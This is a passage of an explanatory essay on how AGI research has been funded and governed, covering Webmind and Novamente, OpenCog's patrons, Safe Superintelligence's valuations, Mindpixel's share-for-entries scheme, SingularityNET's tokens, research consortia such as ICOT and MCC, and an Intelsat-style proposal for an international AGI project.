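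When Webmind failed, its researchers also lost control of what they had made. Siciliano and another bidder planned to buy its intellectual property out of bankruptcy. Goertzel agreed to give the new owners a percentage of his next company in return for permission to use Webmind's designs and code. Others would own the financial prediction software, although he had invented a good part of the technology behind it.

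### Paying for research with client work

Under Goertzel's new plan, Cognitive Bioscience would sell software for analysing gene and protein data, built on a new version of the Webmind design, and spend the profits on increasingly ambitious AI. He wanted $1 million to reach profitability within about a year, and forecast revenue of $20 million to $80 million for 2003. To begin with, $100,000 would pay six Brazilian engineers for six months while he worked unpaid. He admitted that much of the work of building and marketing such products would not bring real AI any closer, but he thought this was the best path available unless somebody offered to fund the research directly.

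Novamente, which he also founded in 2001, similarly used income from contract work in narrow AI (software for one kind of task) to develop its own AGI design. *Ben Goertzel*, a profile on the robotics website Conscious Robots, puts the company's staff at more than 20 and lists clients including the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, the Centers for Disease Control, and the Electric Sheep Company, which built virtual worlds.

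By December 2004, Goertzel was dissatisfied with this arrangement. In *Artificial General Intelligence Research*, a message to fellow enthusiasts, Goertzel (2004) described the revenue from consulting as "minimal" and the resulting progress as "*massively* too sluggish". A draft of his book on the design also said that this was "not the right way to build a thinking machine".

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each consultant costs a firm $100,000 a year and brings in $120,000. The profit from five consultants then pays for one researcher who costs the same, so a firm of 18 people can afford three researchers. In 2010 Goertzel thought that reasonably fast progress would require 33 people for five years, at a cost of about $25 million in the United States. That is 165 person-years of work, which would take three researchers 55 years.

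Client work also influences what those researchers build. Goertzel said that, apart from the core infrastructure, the 40 percent of his design that existed in 2010 had been chosen largely for its usefulness in Novamente's projects, rather than as the best foundation for AGI. The diversion problem arises because a client who wants better text analysis will pay for a language component, but probably not for the parts that would let a system set its own goals or learn from experience in a simulated world. After ten years the company may have many useful components but lack the ones that would make them work together, and Goertzel observed that 40 percent of a brain does not do 40 percent of what a whole brain does.

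The arrangement did keep some of the Webmind team together after their investors had gone, and nobody could close the company by refusing to fund another round. Goertzel also thought that the years without a large team had given him time to improve the design. But slow progress made it harder to raise the money needed to speed up. He had spoken to several people rich enough to pay for the whole plan, and many were respectful but not confident that it would work. If they asked an AI expert at their local university, they were likely to hear that human-level AI was centuries away. He concluded that he needed a demonstration as startling as the Soviet satellite Sputnik, but he could not easily build one without the money.

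### A nonprofit beside the company

Goertzel also tried pairing each company with a nonprofit, so that donors could pay for research no client wanted. In June 2001 he offered the Real AI Institute to people who would rather donate than invest. He expected it to raise much less than Cognitive Bioscience, because his early enquiries suggested that a start-up would be far easier to fund than pure research.

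Its counterpart at Novamente was the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute (AGIRI). Goertzel called it the nonprofit side of the project and admitted it had not been very active. In December 2004 AGIRI set out to raise $80,000 so that, by the end of 2005, Novamente's system could control a character in a simulated world and communicate with others there. AGIRI said this would help attract larger research grants and might also lead to commercial work, for instance with robotics firms. At the rates Goertzel had quoted for Brazilian engineers in 2001, $80,000 would have paid nearly five people for six months.

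A nonprofit of this kind can attract gifts that a company would struggle to get, and can spend them on the parts of a design that clients ignore. But Novamente's software was proprietary, so if donors paid to improve it, the company's owners stood to gain. That may break the legal limits on whom a charity can benefit, and donors may object even if it is legal. A charity could instead keep the rights to whatever its donors paid for, but the company would then need permission to use improvements to its own system. Making the code available to everyone avoids both problems.

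Novamente released part of its code as open source in 2008, and this became the basis of the OpenCog project. The GNU Affero General Public License, which covers the code, lets anyone use, change and sell it. Those who distribute a modified version, or run one as an online service, must offer their users the source code on the same terms. Novamente kept the copyright in the code it had written, so it could still use that code in closed products, but it needed other contributors' permission to do the same with theirs.

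The release gave donors and volunteers some assurance that they were not simply enriching a company. It was also irreversible, and it meant that nobody could sell investors exclusive rights to the code. In January 2005, Yudkowsky wrote that everyone would die if Novamente ever succeeded. Three years later, his institute helped start OpenCog with Novamente's code, and Goertzel soon became the institute's director of research. Yudkowsky later explained that he and Goertzel each thought the other mostly harmless. A funder who thought Novamente more likely to succeed would have had good reason to object.

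### OpenCog's patrons

Open-source code did not bring in much money. In 2010 OpenCog had probably secured enough money to employ a handful of full-time staff for two years. Some graduate students at Xiamen University in China were using the code to control robots, and Novamente still paid for small improvements through its client projects.

OpenCog set up a foundation in 2011. According to LittleSis, a database of links between influential people and organisations, its main supporters include Novamente, the Singularity Institute, Hong Kong Polytechnic University with government grants, and SingularityNET, a network for trading AI services. Another was Hanson Robotics, which used OpenCog to run its humanoid robot Sophia as a meditation assistant. Backers who also use a project may support it for longer than donors would, but they can divert it, as clients can.

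The list also includes the foundation of Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who pleaded guilty in Florida in June 2008 to procuring a person under 18 for prostitution. In June 2009, Goertzel emailed Epstein to ask for money for a meeting of AI researchers (*funding sought for Human-Level AI Roadmapping workshop at U. Tennessee Knoxville*, 2009). In 2019, federal prosecutors charged Epstein with sex trafficking of minors, and he died in jail before trial.

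A group that most foundations and investors have turned down will find it hard to refuse a willing patron. Private patrons attract AGI researchers because one rich person can approve an unusual project without a committee, but this also means that no committee checks the patron. The connection remains public for decades, even though the money may be spent within a year. Investors can cause similar trouble. A scandal about one of Webmind's investors helped to make its last funding round fail. In both cases the group suffered for conduct unrelated to its research, and having many small backers would have limited the damage.

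### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has the kind of funding that Goertzel wished for in 2001. Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded it in June 2024 to build a safe superintelligence without the distraction of revenue targets and commercial products. Three months later, when it had ten employees, it raised $1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion, according to *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. In April 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. The investment firm Greenoaks led that round, and Google's parent company Alphabet and the chip maker Nvidia took part.

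Nvidia invested in SSI again in July 2026. NVIDIA (2026) described the investment only as "substantial", but eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever's SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) gives a reported figure of $5 billion. SSI expects access to Nvidia's newest chips to give it ten times as much computing power within a year. Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reported that SSI had no product, no revenue and no plans to sell anything soon at the time. SSI explained that "our research is worth scaling".

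Its total funding is less clear. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) puts it at more than $7 billion, citing PitchBook, a firm that tracks private investments. *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), from another Chinese site, 智东西, reports that SSI had raised that much before Nvidia's latest deal, which would bring the total to about $12 billion. Both totals are more than a hundred times what the Singularity Institute took in from 2010 to 2024.

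The old venture calculation cannot justify these prices. With a 1 percent chance of success and 50 percent dilution, a fund that bought shares at a $32 billion valuation would need an exit of $19.2 trillion, more than any company has ever been worth. Investors must think success is much more likely, or accept a smaller return. If they assume a 20 percent chance and 30 percent dilution, the required growth falls to 3 / (0.2 × 0.7), or about 21 times, and the exit to roughly $690 billion. That is still enormous, but investors have now seen AI companies with very large revenues, and have seen from Anthropic's listing how much money such a company can raise.

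An investor may also make money before anyone knows whether the research has worked. Those who bought shares in SSI at a $5 billion valuation had a paper gain of about six times their money seven months later, after allowing for dilution. They could profit by selling to a later investor even if SSI never built a superintelligence. The danger is that the later investor is also counting on reselling the shares, as everyone at Webmind was until the market fell.

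SSI's shares could still be worth something if it fails, because large companies now pay heavily for AI researchers. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI, which refused, and Gross later left to join Meta. Suppose that, besides the 20 percent chance of success, there is a 40 percent chance that somebody buys SSI for $32 billion. The exit investors need if SSI succeeds falls only from about $690 billion to $620 billion, but their chance of losing everything falls from 80 percent to 40 percent. That lower risk matters a great deal to a fund manager who hopes to raise another fund.

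Nvidia's calculation is different because it sells the chips SSI needs. If SSI spent all of a $5 billion investment on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia made 70 cents of gross profit on each dollar, Nvidia would get back $3.5 billion and would in effect have paid $1.5 billion for $5 billion worth of shares. The discount is smaller if Nvidia could have sold the chips to someone else, which is likely while they are scarce. But SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, so Nvidia also won a customer from a competitor. Nvidia has made a similar arrangement with Thinking Machines Lab, another start-up founded by former OpenAI staff. Nvidia says the lab will install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia systems.

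SSI also gave Nvidia a rare look at its secret research before Nvidia invested, and the two companies will work together on Nvidia's current and future computing platforms. Such access partly meets Rogers's demand for proper checks, but only for a company with the expertise to judge the research. Outsiders have to rely largely on Sutskever's reputation, since SSI had released no notable models or papers by July 2026.

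Even with this much money, SSI may still have faced pressure to release a product. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards one. One of them, Gavin Baker, said SSI intended to launch its first language model within days. A product would probably divert SSI from research less than consulting diverted Novamente, because SSI could sell the same model its researchers want to study. But SSI would need staff to run the service and support customers, and it had only a little over 50 employees.

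## Shares and tokens for outside contributors

Few AGI projects could raise billions as Safe Superintelligence did, and many could not pay even one programmer. Some of these offered volunteers a share of whatever the project might one day be worth, which costs nothing at the start. The idea was popular outside AI too. In a May 2007 discussion about licences for joint work, quoted in Aryeh (2007), Ryan Schultz took it from the business book *Wikinomics*. A group would build something it owned privately, in which "shares of ownership are apportioned in proportion to how much you brought".

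### From entries to dollars

A project that pays outside contributors in shares or tokens has to record who did what and decide how much each piece of work counts. Suppose two programmers each work 100 hours, and their colleagues judge the first programmer's hours to be worth three times the second's. The first gets 300 points and the second gets 100, which entitles them to 75 and 25 percent of whatever goes to contributors. The weights do not have to be exact, but contributors have to accept them, because people who feel cheated will leave.

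The founders and investors will want part of the company too, so the project also has to set aside a fixed percentage for contributors, called a pool. When somebody buys the company, or it begins to pay out its revenue, each contributor receives

payout = total paid out × contributors' pool × (own points / everyone's points).

If a project collects short statements and awards equal points for each, someone who wrote 1,400 of its 1.4 million entries has 0.1 percent of the points. If contributors hold 20 percent of the company and it sells for $10 million, they share $2 million and this person receives $2,000. At two minutes an entry, that is about $43 an hour. But if the chance of such a sale was 1 in 100 when the person did the work, the expected pay was about 43 cents an hour.

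The percentage also falls as other people add entries. If the total doubles to 2.8 million entries and the contributor adds nothing, the payout drops to $1,000, unless the bigger database sells for more. If new investors also buy half of the company and the pool shrinks to 10 percent, the payout drops to $500. Someone typing statements into a website can't negotiate protection against this, though a venture fund can negotiate some before it invests.

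### Mindpixel

Chris McKinstry, a Canadian who operated telescopes at an observatory in Chile, launched Mindpixel in July 2000. He asked visitors to its website to enter true or false propositions, such as "the sky is blue". He believed that enough of them could train a neural network to think like a person. Each submission earned 20 shares in his company, according to *Like Minds* (Kushner, 2008), a magazine feature about McKinstry and a rival. Mindpixel also had a referral programme, as Techdirt noted at the time in *Donate Your Brain to AI Science*.

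McKinstry also promised contributors voting rights. In *Chris McKinstry Replies*, his answers to readers of the technology site Slashdot, he said they would have a say in everything from data collection to the distribution of research funds, with voting rights based entirely on how much data they had entered. He planned to show contributors advertisements and give the revenue to scientists working with the data.

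The offer attracted press coverage and many contributors. The Foresight Institute's *Mindpixel project will apply psych test to AI model* reports nearly 40,000 contributing members in more than 200 countries, and McKinstry later thanked nearly 50,000 people. The database held 1.4 million entries by January 2004, and Kushner puts the eventual total at roughly 1.5 million.

McKinstry thought a working mind would need about a billion entries. With that many, the contributor in the example above would have received $2.80 from a $10 million sale. The company would have had to sell for about $7.1 billion for that person to receive $2,000. Most contributors had far less at stake than that person, since $2 million divided among 50,000 people is $40 each.

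None of them received anything. McKinstry had compared the project to inventing teleportation and asked, "How could you put a value on that?" But he never found a commercial partner or a use that anyone would pay for. Kushner writes that he apparently had no intention of keeping his promises to the "shareholders". The project ended in 2005, and McKinstry died in January 2006. Two cognitive scientists who had worked with him used the data in a decision-making experiment published in 2008.

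A better formula would not have helped Mindpixel's contributors, because there was no money to divide. They had taken the same kind of risk as Webmind's investors, but their stakes were so small that hardly any of them would have thought a broken promise worth hiring a lawyer over. McKinstry could recruit them without facing the questions that even a careless investor might ask before investing.

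### Volunteers without shares

In September 2000 Push Singh, a researcher at MIT, announced a similar project called Open Mind Common Sense. He ran it with David Stork, chief scientist at the electronics company Ricoh's Silicon Valley laboratory. Volunteers typed in ordinary facts, for example that every person is younger than their mother. Stork appealed to their altruism. He estimated that Americans had wasted 10 trillion mouse clicks on computer solitaire, and *Common Sense on a Chip* (Saunders 2001) described the project as an attempt to direct solitaire players to "a higher calling".

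Singh called Mindpixel courageous but criticized McKinstry for giving out shares "that will never have any value" instead of making the data public immediately. Stork later said people would not have taken part in Open Mind if they were "making some guy in Chile rich".

Volunteers gave Open Mind hundreds of thousands of statements, according to MIT Media Lab's *archived projects*. Kushner puts the total at more than 700,000 in a little over five years, about half of Mindpixel's. The shares may not explain the difference, because the two projects asked for different kinds of statement and McKinstry's stock offer itself drew news coverage. Many people will also do this kind of work unpaid if it is quick and sounds interesting. McKinstry said he had collected about 450,000 items through a web form in 1995, apparently without offering shares.

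Open Mind's volunteers earned no more than Mindpixel's in the end, but nobody had misled them, and by 2008 a Honda research laboratory was using their data to give its robots some common sense. Open Mind had no share scheme, but it did have MIT's backing. When Singh criticised Mindpixel's website, McKinstry conceded the point and replied that Singh had not had to write everything "all by your lonesome". Shares can replace wages for people who contribute in their spare time, but a project still needs money for servers and a few people to run it.

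### Yan King Yin's jointly owned project

Yan King Yin, an AI developer who also posted as YKY, wanted the contributors to own everything. In November 2007, his *invitation to join an intelligent agent project* (YKY, 2007) asked programmers to help build a general AI system with eight modules, for tasks such as deduction, planning, language and vision. Members would work through a website he was still developing. They would vote on decisions, with more votes for those who had contributed more, and would also vote on whom to admit. All members could see the project's contents, and any income would go automatically to contributors.

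These terms removed the dominant founder but gave members a reason to keep others out. A newcomer expected to earn 10 percent of the points would leave the existing members with 90 percent. They gain only if the newcomer makes the project more than about 11 percent more valuable, which is very hard to judge when the project has no product.

The programmers who replied did not discuss the terms. One insulted Yan, and others told him he had posted in the wrong place.

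Yan got more useful criticism five years later. In *wanted* (2012), he asked the AGI mailing list and two other groups for help with two tasks that might each take a few weeks. Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist known for his work on data compression, wanted to see a specification, a test and a way of scoring the results. He assumed the reward was recognition rather than "play money or real money", so he thought it was important to know the project's purpose and how anyone could tell whether it was succeeding. Mahoney said several years of work had produced only some slides about logic and "a couple of toy programs". Yan suggested that the software could pick out answers from Google's search results, and two days later he reported that a prototype could parse the sentence "John loves Mary" using six rules.

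Mahoney's demand for a test matters to any system of credits. Without a test, members cannot tell whether a piece of work has brought the project closer to its goal, so the credits measure only how much work people have done.

He also thought the job was far too big for a group of volunteers. He estimated that collecting the knowledge that only individuals have would cost about $10,000 a person, or $100 trillion for a world of 10 billion people. He argued that an AGI should learn common knowledge and grammar from ordinary text, which is roughly what language models later did. Their developers took much of the text from the web, usually without asking or paying the people who wrote it, and had little need for volunteers to type in facts one at a time.

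### Counting the work

Awarding shares for each entry encourages contributors to submit many entries, even if they add little. A contributor can ask whether a cat is an animal, then repeat the question for a hundred other species. Every answer is correct and earns 20 shares, but together they add almost nothing to the database. One Mindpixel entry was "Is the Mindpixel project just a scam to make Chris McKinstry famous?" A user who commented on Techdirt's article had quit soon after joining because getting through the junk was tedious.

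McKinstry made contributors check one another's entries, which he considered a significant advantage over Open Mind. Checking catches false statements but does little about trivial ones, and it can also reject good ones. The same user complained that the system treated a nuclear physicist like anybody else, so that it would only get facts right if most people knew them. This suited McKinstry's aim of modelling an average mind, but it would have been a problem for a company hoping to sell expert knowledge.

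Colleagues can judge software more closely than strangers can judge a list of facts. In *peer-review system to recognize contributors*, Shanks (2010) announced a company that would help open-source projects reward contributors based on peer reviews of their work. The reward might be money from a corporate sponsor or a greater say in the project, and the company would share any profits of its own with developers in the same way. Reviewers can tell a difficult repair from a thousand lines of padding, but reviewing takes up the best programmers' time, and friends can agree to rate each other highly.

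Villa (2010), in *peer-review system to recognize contributors*, replied the same day with references to research on how money affects intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. The worry is that a volunteer who is proud to help for nothing may feel exploited when offered $40. Mindpixel is some evidence against a strong form of this worry, because tens of thousands of people contributed even though they were offered shares. It is weaker evidence about programmers, whose contributions take weeks instead of minutes.

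Early and late contributors also want different rules. A participant in the online thread *Discussion on Corporate Structuring* suspected that a project was hurting its recruitment by issuing points that never expired. Newcomers could see that the project had already allocated a large portion of the points. Suppose the early members hold 90,000 points and a newcomer earns 10,000, or 10 percent of the total. If the old points had lost half their value with age, the newcomer would have 18 percent. Letting points lose value makes joining more attractive, but it reduces the share of the people who worked when success was least likely, and newcomers know that their own points will eventually lose value too.

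Later venture investors pay more for each share because the company has already survived some of its risks. A project could similarly award fewer points for the same work as it matures, but this would make recruitment even harder. The participant in the thread admitted to guessing and called the whole subject "unexplored territory".

### Open code and securities law

A share in a project is worth little if everyone can take the project's work for free. *[Idea Bin] Sharesware*, a proposal on a site for programmers, addresses this problem for open-source software, which is hard to sell because most licences let users give it away. The proposal would make customers part-owners. The founder would begin with all the shares, each buyer would get one new, temporary share, and people who improved the software would also get shares. A founder with 100 shares who sold 900 copies would own 10 percent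 of the company until the buyers' shares expired. Few founders would accept that, and customers who only wanted the software would still have no reason to pay.

Yan's project faced the same conflict. Genifer's *agi book*, a jointly written account of the theory behind his system, is under the same GNU Affero licence as OpenCog's code. A company could use code released under that licence without paying the credit holders.

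McKinstry tried to avoid the problem by making the Mindpixel database available for anything except commercial use. That left him something to sell, but it also left volunteers building a private company's asset, which Singh and Stork disliked.

Securities law is another obstacle. In the United States, a company generally has to register its shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or qualify for an exemption before it offers them to the public. Giving the shares away does not avoid this requirement. In July 1999, a year before Mindpixel opened, the SEC brought its first cases over "free stock" on the internet, which companies had given to people who signed up with a website or recruited others. The SEC treated the gifts as sales because the companies got something of value in return. It would probably have viewed Mindpixel's offer of twenty shares for an entry, plus its referral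 programme, in much the same way.

Success would have made matters worse for Mindpixel, because American companies with more than $10 million in assets and at least 500 holders of a class of their shares had to publish regular financial reports at the time. If Mindpixel had become valuable, it would have had about 50,000 shareholders, most of them owning a few dollars' worth.

### SingularityNET's token

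Tokens seemed to avoid some of these difficulties. A token is a digital unit that people can hold and trade on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. A project can send tokens to thousands of strangers without keeping a register of shareholders. In 2017, Goertzel founded SingularityNET, the network for trading AI services that has supported OpenCog. It sold tokens to the public that December. Customers can use the tokens to pay developers for services on the network.

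Holders of SingularityNET's tokens can spend or sell them, and have at times been able to vote with them. But the tokens are not shares in the organisation, and give holders no claim on its profits or ownership of the AI its researchers develop.

This weakens the link between the network's success and the holder's reward. Suppose customers buy $10 million worth of services a year, and each token changes hands 50 times a year. The purchases then require only $200,000 worth of tokens, so they support a price of only $200 for 0.1 percent of the tokens. Any higher price depends on people holding tokens in the hope that the price will rise. A shareholder with 0.1 percent of a profitable company can wait for dividends, but a token holder has to sell to make money.

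Tokens may also be subject to securities law. American courts ask whether people have put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others. One person might buy a token to pay for translation software, which probably doesn't meet this test, while another buys the same token because Goertzel might build AGI, which comes much closer to meeting it.

In 2024 SingularityNET formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance with two other blockchain projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, and the three began to merge their tokens. Holders could exchange 1,000 SingularityNET tokens for about 433 Fetch.ai tokens. Ocean Protocol withdrew in October 2025. Someone who had bought tokens because they believed in Goertzel's research therefore ended up invested in a group of projects whose membership could change.

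By 2026 tokens were a smaller part of Goertzel's plans. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, he announced a new organisation in two parts. A foundation would hold the open-source research code and the mission, under governance that nobody could revoke, while OpenBGI Labs would do business through joint ventures in fields such as medicine and robotics. SingularityNET and the alliance would distribute the software and provide tokens "where needed". Goertzel also sought substantial capital from institutions and wealthy families on terms that respected the mission. He promised a later appeal to the thousands of developers he hoped would build on the code, but did not say what they would receive in return.

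### Whether many small owners could stop a project

McKinstry accepted that a conscious machine could be dangerous. In *Artificial Reality*, an interview he reposted, McKinstry (2001) said that people could control everything that went into such a machine, and would test and certify its behaviour before releasing it. If he had kept his promise about votes, the contributors who had typed in the most statements would have had the most say over that test. He also expected humans to lose an eventual contest for resources with immortal machines, "and rightfully so".

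An owner with a $40 stake has no financial reason to spend a day reading a safety report, and would lose the $40 if the project stopped. Most owners would not vote, so a few heavy contributors would decide. The project could not show all the owners confidential evidence of a danger without in effect publishing it. Even consulting everyone is a burden, and the participant in *Discussion on Corporate Structuring* thought the work of involving a whole community in a decision could deter people from making one.

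Yan's 2012 discussion shows a difficulty besides the numbers. Ivan Vodišek, who was keen to help, wrote that he would not dare to run an autonomous AI because one mistake could be catastrophic, and proposed a database under human control instead. Mahoney answered that there was no risk of their ever building anything dangerous. Yan did not respond to this, and Vodišek dropped it, saying that nobody had taken him seriously. Within days he offered to write a parser for the project. Under the voting rule Yan had proposed in 2007, Vodišek would have needed to do such work to have a say, so a rule like this gives the least power to people who refuse to work on a system because they think it is dangerous.

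Goertzel fears the opposite failure, in which one party takes control. He argues that nobody, himself included, should be trusted with the first human-level AI, and that if a single faction can capture the technology, one almost certainly will. He also argues that governments and large companies will hesitate to depend on software that one board decision or takeover could redirect. His proposal addresses Yudkowsky's earlier fear of an investor with voting control. But governance that nobody can revoke also binds people who later find a good reason to change course, as MIRI did when it gave up building AGI.

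A project could instead give contributors a claim on profits but no votes, and leave safety decisions to a small board with access to the evidence. The contributors would then depend on the board to keep its word, much as Mindpixel's contributors depended on McKinstry.

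## Consortia of companies or governments

Volunteers with $40 stakes could not bargain over their terms, but the large companies and governments that form consortia can.

Suppose a research programme costs $30 million and would be worth $10 million to each of ten computer makers. None of them would pay for it alone, but all would gain if they split the cost and paid $3 million each. A company that could read the results without paying would gain even more, so every member is tempted to drop out and wait for the others to do the research. Companies that pay for joint research therefore often keep the results from outsiders for some years.

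If one company could earn $50 million by being the only one with the technology, however, it would do better to pay the whole $30 million itself and share nothing. Rivals mostly cooperate on research that is far from becoming a product, and a company that expects AGI to be worth trillions has little reason to accept a tenth share.

Members also have a reason to hold back their best people. Suppose a researcher's work is worth $2 million a year to her employer, but would be worth $5 million a year at the consortium, shared equally among its ten members. Lending her would make the group $3 million better off, but her employer would give up $2 million and get back $500,000.

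### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project. The project's goal was narrower than AGI. It was meant to produce computers that could draw conclusions from stored knowledge, with about a thousand processors working at once. Kahaner (1993) reports in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* that the government and private companies jointly set up an institute called ICOT to run the project, and that MITI paid the whole research budget. The budget was about 54 billion yen over 11 years, with 8 billion in the first three years, 22 billion in the next four and the rest in the last four. Ishikawa (1993) converts the total to $417 million in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. That is more than six times what MIRI took in from 2010 to 2024.

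The companies mainly contributed people. Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*, counts 90 staff at ICOT in the 1991 financial year and another 500 people at companies working for it under subcontract. Computer makers such as Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC lent researchers, usually for about three years. By the end some had stayed for four or five, which Uchida calls too long, and ICOT had to negotiate with their employers to keep the ones it most needed. About 30 researchers from ICOT and the companies moved to major universities in the early 1990s. This was good for Japanese science, but such losses make companies reluctant to lend people.

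Employers did benefit from the project. In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, Warren thought that returning staff brought research experience into Japanese industry. Evan Tick, an American computer scientist who worked at ICOT, noted that the project put engineers from different companies in regular contact, which their corporate culture normally did not allow.

ICOT and the companies produced five models of parallel computer, the largest with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. On some problems the software's speed increased almost in proportion to the number of processors, and one program solved open problems in algebra. But the main software ran only on these special machines. A MITI committee concluded that the results were academically valuable but too far from the market's needs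 for companies to sell them within a few years. Most foreign reviewers praised the vision but considered the lack of commercially competitive hardware the main failure, according to Tick's *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992).

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, object that the project's purpose was basic research for the benefit of the world, not to make Japanese industry more competitive. MITI's policy on results supports them, and companies spending their own money would have found such a policy hard to justify. Tech Monitor reported that the ministry would give Japanese and foreign companies free access to the patents and copyrights on the final machine. In August 1992 ICOT began giving its software away, and MITI then paid another 2.6 billion yen over two years, largely to make it run on ordinary computers. By late 1994 more than 2,100 people had copied over 12,000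 files.

Warren's main complaint was that nobody can plan ten years of basic research in advance, and that fixed phases, milestones and hardware deliverables had kept ICOT from changing direction. ICOT's funding was less certain than its plan, because MITI had to negotiate each year's budget with the finance ministry. After Webmind failed, Goertzel had wished for the opposite, secure funding and a flexible plan.

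### MCC and Cyc

Warren lists the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) among the projects outside Japan that the perceived Japanese threat stimulated. A group of American computer and chip companies founded it in Austin, Texas, in 1982. They had to pay for the research themselves and worry about antitrust law, which let people harmed by collusion between competitors sue for three times their losses. In 1984 Congress limited such claims to actual losses for joint research projects that registered with the government.

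MCC's members chose which research programmes to pay for. MCC owned the results, and the companies that had funded a programme could use them for about three years before MCC licensed them more widely. This gave members a reason to pay instead of waiting, but a member that skipped a programme had no early right to its results.

MCC's founders had expected member companies to lend many of the researchers. Its first chief executive, the retired admiral Bobby Ray Inman, rejected many of the people the companies offered and hired heavily from outside. That probably improved the research, but it left fewer people to take the results back to the companies. This transfer of results was one of the clearer benefits of Japan's system of lending researchers.

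In 1984 Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher from Stanford, joined MCC and started Cyc, the common-sense knowledge project whose long survival puzzled Goertzel. Cyc survived its first decade in large part because several large companies shared the cost, so none of them had to believe very strongly in a project that might take decades.

In the mid-1990s, after MCC had turned towards shorter-term work, Lenat moved Cyc out of the consortium and into a separate company, Cycorp. Its money came largely from contracts with the American government, including defence and intelligence agencies, and from work for private companies. Novamente paid for research in a similar way, but Cycorp could use much of its contract work to extend Cyc's body of knowledge, so its clients probably diverted it less. Cycorp kept the full system private, but released a smaller free version, OpenCyc, in 2002 and withdrew it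 in 2017. The company outlasted MCC, whose board voted in 2000 to dissolve the consortium.

### How Intelsat tied votes to investment

Some current proposals would have governments build AGI together. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, bases its proposal, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), on Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed Intelsat's first agreement in 1964.

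Members put in capital and paid for the service they used. In exchange, they earned a return on their capital and got free access to all inventions and technical data. They also got a share of the contracts if their companies matched others on price and quality. COMSAT, a private company created by Congress, managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

In Intelsat, a country that expected to use the network more had to invest more and got more votes. Intelsat estimated use from international telephone traffic and domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres. Including those domestic calls favoured the United States because of places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. The United States began with about 60 percent of the votes, and the agreement guaranteed it at least 50.5 percent however many countries joined.

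For fourteen kinds of important decision, however, the United States also needed members with another 12.5 percent of the votes, so it had to win over some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including those on budgets and contracts, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 percent, so the United States could then overrule Europe with their support. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

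In exchange for these terms, the United States promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of the votes at 40 percent, however much the country used the system. Everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to make such a promise if it expects its lead in AI to grow.

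### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this history into a detailed plan. Its author, the philosopher William MacAskill, has also posted it as *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), though he presents it as work in progress. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work, and the members would own it as follows:

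| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | In proportion to equity |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | In proportion to equity |
| All countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves | 10% | In proportion to equity, but a seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment |
| Later buyers | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only; companies and individuals receive profits |

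With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine countries. These decisions include which values the AI should follow, when to deploy it, and whether to release its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The United States could block any of them, because everyone else would hold only 48 percent. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that giving other countries a say over only a few decisions captures most of the benefit of an international project and makes it less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

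The allies' influence could be weaker than it looks. If companies bought all 23 percent of the equity for sale, the United States would hold 67.5 percent of the voting equity (52 of 77 percentage points). It could then reach two-thirds alone, unless the rules also counted non-voting equity. The requirement for six founders' consent would still protect the allies, but the draft treaty attached to the plan omits it.

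MacAskill also wants physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, six of whom would have to agree to decrypt them. The allies would have good reason to insist on these safeguards. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full cooperation on atomic energy would continue after the war, but in 1946 Congress cut Britain off from the technology it had helped to develop.

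The secrecy is a large departure from Intelsat, whose members could see all the technical data. Even so, Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, doubts that an international project could prevent leaks. He argues that in a laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, staff from all over the world, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, might steal a model before anyone had made it safe. Forethought's plan reduces this risk by starting with a few allies and leaving the research to contractors, but Forethought accepts that involving more countries could make security harder.

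Speed is another worry. Intelsat's first agreement came two years after the American law that authorised it, and the permanent one came about four years after talks began. MacAskill would likewise begin with an interim treaty among a few countries and leave the hardest questions for later. He thinks foreign researchers might be more willing to join a shared project than one that left the United States wholly dominant. To attract companies, he would offer training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Contractors could still keep their best ideas for themselves, as the members of any consortium are tempted to do.

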